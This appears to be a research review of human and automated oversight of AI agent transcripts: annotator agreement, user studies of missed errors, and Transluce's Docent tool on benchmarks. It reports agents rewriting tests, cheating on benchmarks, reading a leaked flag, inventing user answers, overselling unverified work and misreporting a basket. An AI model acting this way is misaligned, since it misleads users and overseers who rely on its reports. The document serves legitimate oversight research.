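Some failures are also hard to trace to one step. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs of agents that operate a desktop computer. In 12.7% of them, the main problem was that the agent used up its allowed actions before finishing. In another run, an agent waited 96 times in a row because it believed a command was still running, when the command had never reached the terminal. Reviewers could agree on what happened in that run and still disagree about which wait was the mistake.

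There is also good evidence that annotators miss things. In *LongRCA Bench*, agreement on the exact step rose from 24.7% in the practice round to 40.3% in the main round. Both rounds used the same annotators and the same definition, so a clearer definition can't explain the improvement. If the runs were equally hard in both rounds, better searching and record-keeping removed about a fifth of the original disagreement, although the annotators may also have become more used to applying the rules. The short labelling times also suggest that annotators missed things.

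A person reading a run from the beginning can easily miss an error because it often looks harmless when it occurs. In the runs that Hu and colleagues studied, the median delay between the root cause and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. In 60% of the runs where such a sign appeared, it appeared only at the final step.

Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by building their tasks from parts with known answers, so the correct value at each stage was known. They define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent took while the task was still solvable and never undid. Finding that action depends less on the reviewer's judgement when the correct values are known, but developers rarely have them for real work.

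Asking annotators to read each other's rationales could separate the two sources of disagreement. Annotators who say they overlooked the evidence disagreed because of how they read the transcript, while those who saw it and still reject the conclusion disagreed because the question allows more than one reasonable answer. In *LongRCA Bench*, the experts who settled disagreements had the annotators' rationales, and the team dropped only 5% of all runs for any reason, which suggests that the experts could usually defend one answer. The low drop rate doesn't show that the annotators had missed evidence, because a rule such as "choose the earliest" will also settle a dispute between two reasonable readings.

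### Easier questions

People agree more when they only have to decide whether a run succeeded. Hu and colleagues had ten graduate students in AI mark each item on a rubric, a written list of what the agent had to achieve. A run counted as complete if it passed every item. For three of the agents, a second person independently labelled 30% of the runs, and the kappas for full completion were 0.77, 0.86 and 0.88.

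The figures for the agents with kappas of 0.77 and 0.88 need checking. After rounding, they match those the paper gives for agreement between people and a model judge, so one set may be a copying error. The kappa of 0.86 is not affected. It is for an agent that rarely succeeds, and the two annotators agreed on 98.6% of its runs. Chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, so kappa is the better guide here. The students also marked the root-cause step in each failed run, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed on it.

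*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found similar agreement for agents that use websites. Six researchers who work on web agents judged 1,302 runs by reading the agent's reasoning and actions alongside screenshots. A second person also judged a subset of these runs, and the two reviewers agreed about success in 89.3% of them. If between a quarter and a half of the runs in the subset succeeded, kappa would be between 0.7 and 0.8.

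Reviewers judging success choose between only two answers, and much of the evidence is in the final state of the website or computer. Side effects are harder to judge because they can occur anywhere in the run. The same researchers recorded whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences, such as buying several irrelevant products when the user wanted one. The 89.3% applies only to success, so it doesn't measure how consistently people notice such actions. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, was much worse at judging them than at judging success. The experts' labels confirmed over 60% of its claims that a run had succeeded, but only about 7% of its claims of a side effect.

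These results favour whole-run feedback in one respect, since it can collect the judgement that people make most consistently. But two people who agree that a run failed may be thinking of different mistakes, and their verdicts alone won't show this.

### Ranking methods with noisy labels

Labels that are unreliable for a single run can still be useful across hundreds of runs. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to compare six automatic methods for finding the root-cause step. Their own method, RCTA, has a model summarise the run in segments and propose suspect steps. It then retrieves the earlier instructions behind those steps and checks whether they already contained the error. RCTA found the labelled step in 24.1% of all 1,140 runs, compared with 13.2% for the next best method.

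LongRCA Bench tested whether this ranking depended on whose labels were used. For each of the 294 runs with several labels, it picked one annotator's label at random, then scored all six methods against those labels. It repeated this process 10,000 times. RCTA had the highest exact accuracy every time, usually by 3.1 to 8.8 percentage points. When answers within five steps of the label also counted as correct, RCTA still came first in 99.7% of draws, but the order of all six methods was less stable and stayed the same in only 72%.

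A calculation explains why the top method still ranks first when some labels are wrong. If a share *p* of labels is right, and the wrong labels are unrelated to any method's answers, a method with true accuracy *a* will score about *pa*. The wrong labels shrink every score by the same proportion, so the order stays the same but the gaps narrow. Large differences remain visible, but methods that were already close become hard to tell apart.

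Across the redraws, RCTA matched a randomly chosen annotator's step in an average of 23.5% of these runs, while a second annotator matched it in about 40%. RCTA's score is therefore poor, but the best score a method can realistically get against one person's label is much closer to 40% than to 100%.

The redraws can't detect mistakes the annotators shared. They all used summaries from an early version of DeepSeek V4 Flash to navigate the transcripts. RCTA also starts from summaries, and in the main comparison DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote them. If these summaries led the annotators and RCTA to the same parts of a transcript, RCTA would have an advantage in every draw. On a smaller set of 200 runs, RCTA also had the highest exact accuracy with four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so its lead doesn't depend on sharing a model with the annotators' summaries. Ruling out any advantage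 from the summaries would require labels from people who worked without them.

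## User studies: what people miss when they check an agent's work

The annotators in the labelling projects knew that each run had failed and were looking for the reason. Someone who has just received an answer from an agent doesn't know whether the agent made a mistake, and will rarely spend half an hour checking. In controlled studies, people in this position have missed around half of the errors, and often felt sure of their judgement.

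### Errors in a long log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies by a team mostly from Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and edits files. Its screen shows a readable version of the transcript, with the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and regular screenshots.

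In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12. They missed several kinds of error:

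- The agent guessed a fact it couldn't find. In six of the aquarium runs it estimated the youth ticket price. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct total.
- It made an assumption without drawing attention to it. The aquarium has separate prices for residents of Washington State, and the agent took the family to be non-residents. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.
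- It searched too little. In most of the wrong recipe runs, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on the page.
- Its account didn't match what it had done. One log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

A reader can catch the mismatch in the basket by comparing the log with a screenshot. An incomplete search is harder to catch because it leaves no faulty line in the transcript. The reader has to know where else the agent should have looked. Participants also left some problems uncorrected after noticing them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it. Another accepted five of the six relevant recipes as "probably good enough".

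### Replacing the log with a summary

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the main actions, another was a short written justification with links to screenshots, and the third was a checklist of the answer's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, used these displays to judge finished runs. The agent's answer was wrong in two of every three runs.

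Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written justification and 65% with the checklist. They took 525 seconds per answer with the checklist and about 390 with each of the others. Each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks could explain part of the difference. There were also only 23 judgements of wrong answers for each display.

The participants' written reasons suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. If an agent visits the right websites in the right order, its flowchart looks reasonable even when the agent has misread one of the pages. But people also struggled without the sequence of events, and went back to the original log more often with the checklist than with either of the other displays. On average, they ranked the full log as the best of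 the four displays for checking an answer and the one they least liked using.

### A better interface made people surer, not more accurate

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log. Each item had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the plain log and four with the checklist added. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

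| | Plain log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Seconds taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

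The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. The new interface did not help people find errors, since they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers both with it and with the plain log. Overall accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted two correct answers that they had rejected when using the plain log.

People were 41 seconds faster on average when they did find an error. With so few judgements, though, the 95% confidence interval for this difference includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

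The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain log, people who accepted an answer were about 1.4 points less confident when it was wrong than when it was correct, so a second reviewer could have checked the low-confidence answers first. With the new interface, people were just as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the correct ones, so a second reviewer could not have used confidence to decide what to check first.

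The interval for the rise in confidence on missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, so it barely excludes zero. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the judgements as independent even though the same 12 people made all of them. A larger study would be needed to confirm the effect.

The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Any tool that builds its summary from the transcript alone could repeat the agent's mistakes. Participants also tended to check the parts where the right answer was clear, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

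Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the two interfaces. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, so 13 out of 24 may be better than most users would manage.

### Checks that could not have found the error

Researchers can plant errors in an agent's work and then follow how each attempt to find one succeeds or fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, checking its code rather than a transcript. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

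Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the planted defect ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues used logs of what participants did to trace where each of the 43 unsuccessful attempts broke down:

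| Where checking broke down | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made further checks that were too general | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 attempts (the first three rows), the participant never produced evidence of the defect. Transcript readers often have the evidence in front of them already, but they still have to find it and understand what it means. A general check can fail there too. In the invented discount-code run, confirming that the final tests passed would not reveal the rewritten test.

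These results also show that checking doesn't ensure people find the errors. Participants went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of the 16 participants said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand. They could be telling the truth and still miss most errors of the kind Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

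Programming skill helped participants fix the silent defects. Those who rated themselves as advanced fixed 57% of them and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced participants and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Controlled studies that plant errors in a long transcript and ask people to find them are hard to find. A study in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) comes closer to the scale of real work, but it also plants the errors in the agent's output rather than its transcript. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to look for 36 errors in an agent-written paper, with access to its code. Four could use an auditing agent, and the other four had to work without AI. With groups this small, the comparison can detect only a large difference.

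### Approving and interrupting in ordinary work

Outside the laboratory, many people supervise an agent while it works instead of reading the transcript afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in over 40%.

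Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for moments when they need to step in. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not check them by hand because of its privacy rules. Users who approve every action also have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing an action. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

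An approval rate alone doesn't show how many errors users let through. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. That rate could come from users who refused exactly the requests that deserved refusal, or from users who clicked without reading. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how often users approve a harmful request.

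There is also less evidence about long tasks than short ones. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied 17 developers who use software agents, and note that the tasks were small enough that the work was easier to review afterwards. In Anthropic's data from customers who build on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

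Organisations can also run short of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The data cover 196,212 proposed code changes. Reviewers read the changed code, not the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. Transcripts are usually much longer than the code changes they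 lead to, so a company that couldn't keep up with the changes would have little chance of reading the transcripts too.

### Misses rise when errors are rare

Participants in the laboratory studies had good reason to expect errors. Half of the answers in the third Microsoft study and two thirds of the agent's solutions in the programming study were wrong. Errors that matter may be much rarer in ordinary use, and psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

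Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this effect with simulated baggage scans. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer in medical images. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Training doesn't remove the effect; *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners.

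The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to correct. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Detection of rare targets improved only when they added short bursts of images with frequent targets and told people how they had done, and this also increased false alarms. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep transcript reviewers alert by adding runs with planted errors.

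How far the effect applies to transcripts depends on its cause. One explanation, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), is that people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. This matters in a task with hundreds of quick decisions, but much less when a reviewer reads for two hours before deciding. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to wandering attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Attention seems at least as likely to wander over 200 pages of tool output as it is during those searches.

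A transcript, like a medical scan, also stays in view for as long as the reviewer wants. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) contrasts this with older research on vigilance, in which people watched for brief signals. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the target disappearing before anyone can look again.

But searchers in these experiments usually know what the target looks like, while a transcript reviewer may have to recognise an error they have never seen before. It is also unclear how to measure rarity in a transcript. If every run in a batch contains one bad step in 150, all of the runs are faulty but fewer than 1% of the steps are, and a reviewer's alertness might depend on either rate. The figures of 7% and 30% therefore can't be applied to transcripts, though it is reasonable to expect more misses when errors are rare. People can also miss many errors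 when errors are common, as in the third Microsoft study, where half of all the answers were wrong and participants missed 46% of the wrong ones.

In the programming study, participants' alertness may have faded quickly after a visible failure. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after the failure, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

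A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty runs, mixed with few correct runs for one group and many for the other. If 2% of runs were faulty, a reviewer would have to judge 1,000 runs to see 20 faulty ones. At just under four minutes per run, the pace in the third Microsoft study, that would take about 65 hours. Reading 1,000 coding transcripts of average length in full would take about 2,500 hours.

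## Docent: a tool that searches and summarises transcripts

Docent, which Transluce released in March 2025, uses a language model to read every transcript in a collection, so that a person reads only the passages relevant to their question. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Introducing Docent* that most tests of agents produce a few numbers, such as a success rate, and discard the rest of what the transcripts contain. A benchmark of 100 tasks with ten runs each produces millions of tokens, and a researcher may well decide that finding a few broken tasks isn't worth hours of reading.

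### From a question to a passage

Suppose the web shop in the earlier example had 1,000 transcripts of agents fixing bugs, and the owner wanted to know how often agents rewrite tests that get in their way. In the first version of Docent, the work would go like this:

1. The owner uploads the transcripts with some details of each run, such as the model, the task and the score. If a task has a known correct solution, the owner can upload that too.
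2. A model reader (a language model that receives a transcript and returns a judgement, a summary or a quotation) summarises each run. It lists the main steps and marks the places where the agent made a mistake, did something unexpected or made important progress.
3. The owner types a question, such as "did the agent change a test so that it would pass?" The model reader looks for this in every transcript and writes a short description of each match.
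4. Docent sorts the descriptions into clusters. A large language model proposes the categories, which here might be changed expected values, deleted tests and skipped tests. A smaller model assigns each description to a category, and Docent adjusts the categories so that they overlap little and leave little out.
5. The owner clicks on an item in a summary, and the transcript opens at that point.

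A model can recognise that an agent rewrote a test, whatever words the agent used. A keyword search would be simpler, but the word "test" appears in almost every coding transcript. The model can also misread a transcript, so the owner needs the link to check a match, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading the whole transcript.

The first version also let users test an explanation. Docent saved snapshots of the virtual machine the agent worked on, so a user could return to an earlier point in the run, edit what the agent had written or seen, and let it continue from there.

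### Missing software in a security benchmark

The first published example was InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent solves a computer-security puzzle to find hidden text, the flag. The puzzles are below university level. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on each of 79 tasks, and it found the flag in 271 of the 395 runs (68.6%).

They then asked Docent to cluster the reasons the agent got stuck. Many failures involved missing software, so they ran a second search and clustered the missing tools by type. They installed 14 packages, including programs for reading image metadata and recorded network traffic, and gave the agent internet access. The success rate rose to 78%, an increase of about 37 successful runs, which is too large to attribute to chance.

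Transluce credits the packages alone for this rise, but internet access must have contributed. One task required the agent to download a file, and the agent solved that task reliably once it could go online. Either way, a security assessment based on the original 68.6% would have understated what GPT-4o could do.

After the repairs, 11 tasks still had no successful run. Meng and colleagues found by hand that four were broken. In one, the agent had found the right flag, but the answer key contained an error involving a backslash. Two required the agent to look at images, which its software didn't support. The fourth asked who owned an internet address, and the owner had changed since the benchmark's designers wrote the task. Without these four tasks, the success rate would be about 82%.

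The agent solved five of the other seven tasks after the researchers gave it a hint or edited its work. In one, it had found a hidden file but not opened it, and it succeeded once someone pointed to the file. These successes don't count towards the model's score, but they show that it had been close to solving those tasks.

The same method exposed a problem in AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents will help with harmful requests. A search found runs in which the agent tried to open files that didn't exist and got an error message containing the folder name "harmful_tools". In one of these runs, Claude then refused to plagiarise a short story. When Meng and colleagues removed the revealing words from the message and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. An accidental clue can therefore make a model look safer than it is, although a single run can't establish how often this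 happened.

On Cybench, a harder set of security tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 12 of 40 tasks at least once. A search for unintended shortcuts found that in one of the 12 it had read the flag in a set-up file left in its environment. When the researchers removed the flag, it failed in ten further attempts. In all three benchmarks, Docent pointed to a possible cause, and the researchers confirmed it by making a change and rerunning the agent.

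### Turning a vague behaviour into a rubric

The question of whether an agent cheated often has no clear answer, unlike the question of whether a package is installed. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Sarah Schwettmann says that even people find it hard to agree on definitions of behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Transluce built an assistant to help Docent users write a rubric for a model to apply. According to Transluce's documentation, the assistant reads a sample of the transcripts, drafts a rubric with a step-by-step decision procedure, and asks the user about borderline cases. The user can also label runs that the rubric got wrong, and the assistant proposes changes based on those labels. When the user is satisfied, a model applies the rubric to the whole collection and Docent counts the matches.

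For the web shop, a borderline case would be a rewritten test like the one in the invented run, which was a correction or tampering depending on what the shop meant to charge. The owner has to decide whether the rubric should count such changes when that is unclear.

A rubric written this way applies one person's definition to every run. This removes the kind of disagreement over what the agent should have done that In and colleagues describe. But another owner might have answered the same questions differently, which would change the count of matches for the same transcripts.

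Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, now does most of the work with a Docent plug-in. In one example from Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the agent investigates why GPT-5.1 Codex does worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. It first uses the stored scores to find the tasks on which the newer model did worse. It then compares the newer model's failed runs on those tasks with the older model's successful ones, groups the differences, and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists training among the tool's uses, since developers can compare a model's behaviour at different stages of training in the same way.

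### Checking the analyst's work

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that an agent analysing transcripts may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or choose examples that support a misleading story. These mistakes are visible only in the log of the agent's work, not in the final report. The log can run to hundreds of lines, so anyone checking the analysis has another long transcript to read.

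Analysis Plans, which Transluce introduced in June 2026, are meant to make that check shorter. The agent writes its analysis as a small program, and Docent displays the program in a web browser as a series of steps. There are two main kinds:

- A query step selects, filters or groups data using fixed rules, for example "all runs that failed". The same query on the same data always gives the same result.
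- A reading step gives a language model a prompt and some material from a query, such as a transcript, and records its answer with citations.

According to *Analysis Plans*, part of Transluce's documentation, Docent makes one call to a language model for each row in a query's result. A query that returns 100 transcripts produces 100 separate readings, each with a short note on the agent's mistakes. Another query can gather the notes into a single row, so that one more call can sort them into categories. If the user changes a later step, Docent reuses the earlier results instead of repeating all the readings.

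Transluce demonstrated the method on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that asks agents to make code changes based on recent contributions to public software projects. A member of the team asked Claude Code to look for cheating. It wrote a plan that selected 200 runs the benchmark had marked as successful, then had GPT-5.5 read each transcript and score it against a rubric for suspicious behaviour. Within about 15 minutes, the team had found instances of cheating. If the transcripts were as long as the average coding run that Xiao and colleagues measured, one person would have needed about 500 hours to read all 200.

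A reviewer can check the design of this plan quickly because it puts in one place details that might be hundreds of lines apart in an ordinary log. The query selects only successful runs and takes the first 200 in order of their identification codes, which is a random sample only if the codes are random. By default, GPT-5.5 has to recognise cheating from the transcript alone, with no other details about the run.

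Approving the plan doesn't ensure that GPT-5.5 will judge the 200 transcripts correctly, so the reviewer still has to open the cited passages. Approval is also optional. Users can have Docent approve reading steps automatically, and sample prompts for the Docent Agent tell it to accept the plan and write the report. The plan remains available afterwards, but only a user who goes back to it will notice a mistake.

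### Inspecting the runs behind a leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a group of outside researchers, tested Docent on a much larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compared nine models on nine benchmarks. They ran agents 21,730 times at a cost of about $40,000, and the models processed or wrote about 2.5 billion tokens.

The researchers used Docent on 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming), CORE-Bench (reproducing published research) and TAU-bench (airline customer service). If these transcripts were as long as an average coding run, reading them once would take about 5,500 hours, or three years of full-time work. The researchers wrote six rubrics for each benchmark, covering violated instructions, failed tool calls, obstacles in the environment, self-correction, double-checking and cheating.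 They started with simple questions and refined them into detailed decision procedures, which GPT-5 applied to every transcript.

The most important discovery Kapoor and colleagues made with Docent was that their TAU-bench agent included tasks from the test among the worked examples it shows the model before it starts. The agent came from the benchmark's official code. The researchers excluded all of its runs, which had cost about $1,000, from their results. They could not have found the leak from success rates, since leaked answers can only raise them.

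The study's most alarming examples of agent behaviour also came from these excluded runs. In one run, with a simulated airline and customer, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000. The benchmark gave this run a score of zero, the same score it would give an agent that did nothing.

For the 1,634 transcripts from the other three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared how often each problem appeared in failed and successful runs.

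| Benchmark | Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broke an instruction | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| AssistantBench | Met an obstacle in the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | Broke an instruction | 10.5% | 0% |
| SciCode | Met an obstacle in the environment | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | Broke an instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| CORE-Bench | Met an obstacle in the environment | 40.3% | 10.6% |

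Obstacles include crashed browsers, missing software and search tools that stop accepting requests. They appear in at least 40% of failed runs on every benchmark, so a large share of the failures may have had little to do with the model's ability.

But some of the gaps in the table follow from how the researchers worded the rubrics. On AssistantBench, a run counts as having met an obstacle only if the agent never gave a final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed. On SciCode, an agent counts as breaking an instruction if its final code contains stray text or wouldn't run, which explains why no successful run broke one. The CORE-Bench figures are more informative, because an agent there could meet an obstacle and still get round it.

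On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases in which an agent came across the answer to its task online, in a copy of the benchmark or a research paper. In at least two of these, the agent didn't use the answer, so at most six of the eight cases were cheating.

Runs in which the agent double-checked its work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may have helped, but agents may also have had more chances to check their work on easier tasks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether fixing a particular failure would have led to success. To find out, they would have had to correct each error and restart the run from there, as Meng and colleagues did for a few InterCode tasks, but they couldn't afford to do this at scale.

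### How many of the flags were right

Kapoor and colleagues also had people check whether Docent's flags were correct. They took one rubric from each of three benchmarks and read at least 30 of the runs it had flagged. The share of flags that people confirm is the tool's precision.

| Rubric | Flags checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, broken instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench, double-checking | 31 | 100% |
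| TAU-bench, broken instructions | 36 | 94% |

These results are good and come from users of Docent rather than its makers, but they cover only a small part of the analysis. People checked two of the 18 rubrics for the three benchmarks in the final results. The third check was on TAU-bench, which the researchers had dropped. The researchers also describe a check on SciCode, but the published table has no figures for it, so the precision of the SciCode rubrics is unknown.

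The precision estimate could also be slightly too high. Everyone who checked a run knew that GPT-5 had flagged it, so anchoring may have led them to confirm some wrong flags. For the AssistantBench rubric, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the runs, and it agreed closely with GPT-5 (a kappa of 0.82). This is some evidence that the verdicts don't depend on one model, although two models can make the same mistake.

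Docent's precision probably varies with the question. When Transluce released Docent, Meng and colleagues wrote that its summaries "often contain false positives". Those summaries flagged anything that seemed interesting, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had refined their rubrics over several rounds and used a newer model. Precision measured on a finished rubric is therefore a poor guide to the precision of a first, loosely worded search.

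### Overstated success in real coding sessions

Benchmark runs may not resemble ordinary use, where tasks are less tidy and have no answer key. Transluce collected about 8,600 transcripts of real work with coding agents for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

One of the behaviours they looked for was overselling, in which an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than it is. Under the rubric, a model lists every claim the agent makes about the state of its work, then searches the transcript for evidence. A claim counts as overselling if the evidence contradicts it, or if the agent says it has verified something it never checked. It doesn't count if the agent discloses the gap in the same message, for instance by saying it hasn't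 run the tests.

Cases are severe if the consequences are serious, such as untested code going live, or if the conduct is flagrant. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about planned software. Its question tool was broken, and all 16 questions went unanswered. The agent invented an answer to each and saved them as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would rely on. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

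Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from the public SWE-chat collection (about 86) and in 0.1% of 3,627 of its own sessions (about four). The study's headline figure of around 2% therefore applies only to SWE-chat, and the rate across both sets is about 1.1%. The difference could come from the users, the tasks or the models. Transluce warns against comparing models on this data because people used them for different work, and the same caution applies to comparing the two groups of users.

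The team put most of its effort into avoiding false alarms. Claude Fable drafted the rubric from a description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers revised it. They ran it on 100 random sessions, read the ones it flagged as severe and revised it again. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe flag, and the researchers reviewed the cases where it disagreed. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge. These checks examine only flagged sessions, so they make it more likely that the 86 or so flagged sessions are severe, but a rubric made stricter in this way can also exclude real cases. The team also compared the rubric with a small set of sessions labelled by hand, which can reveal missed cases, but a behaviour this rare would hardly appear in a small set unless someone had deliberately included examples.

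Transluce reports that models also had more difficulty detecting overselling when an agent misled the user by leaving something out, because the judge then has to examine the whole transcript for what is missing. The final report in the invented discount-code run is an example. Its claim about the tests is true, so a judge would find the overselling only by noticing that the report leaves out the rewritten test.

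### Cases that the model misses

A tool's recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Measuring recall takes much more work than measuring precision. A person can check a flag by opening the cited passage, but to find a missed case they have to read transcripts that the tool passed as clean, most of which really are clean. Kapoor and colleagues give this as their reason for publishing only precision.

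The SWE-chat figures show how much low recall could matter. The judge found about 86 severe cases and passed about 4,700 sessions. If one in every 100 of the passed sessions contained a severe case that the judge had missed, there would be 47 more cases, the true rate would be 2.8% instead of 1.8%, and recall would be about 65%. A person would have to read about 100 of the passed sessions to find each missed case, which would take 250 hours if the sessions were as long as an average coding run.

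Docent users can upload their own labels for a set of runs and compare them with the model's verdicts, which gives precision and recall for that set. People still have to read the transcripts to produce these labels, and AISI likewise includes manual inspection in its seven-step procedure for analysing transcripts. Recall on one rubric is also a poor guide to recall on another, because a model that reliably detects a missing file may still miss an omission in a final report.

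The way a user sets up an analysis can lower recall further. For long transcripts, Transluce suggests having a model summarise each one and then clustering the summaries. If a summary omits an error, that error can't appear in any cluster. Citations don't fully solve this, because each step can cite only the material it received. A claim about a cluster cites the summaries, which the reader has to open to reach the transcripts.

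A badly worded question can produce false findings. Transluce warns in its documentation that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't a meaningful one. If a user suspects that one agent spends less time exploring files than another, Transluce recommends having the model estimate that time separately for each run and then comparing the numbers. It advises users to treat direct comparisons between models as a source of hypotheses to test.

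Missing a case matters less if the same fault occurs in other runs. The missing packages in InterCode affected many runs, and every TAU-bench run used the agent with the leaked examples. Kapoor and colleagues had about 550 TAU-bench transcripts. If the model reader had an independent 1% chance of noticing the leak in each transcript, it would have had over a 99% chance of noticing it at least once. The real probability would be lower, because a model that overlooks something once is likely to overlook it again, but a repeated fault still gives it many chances.

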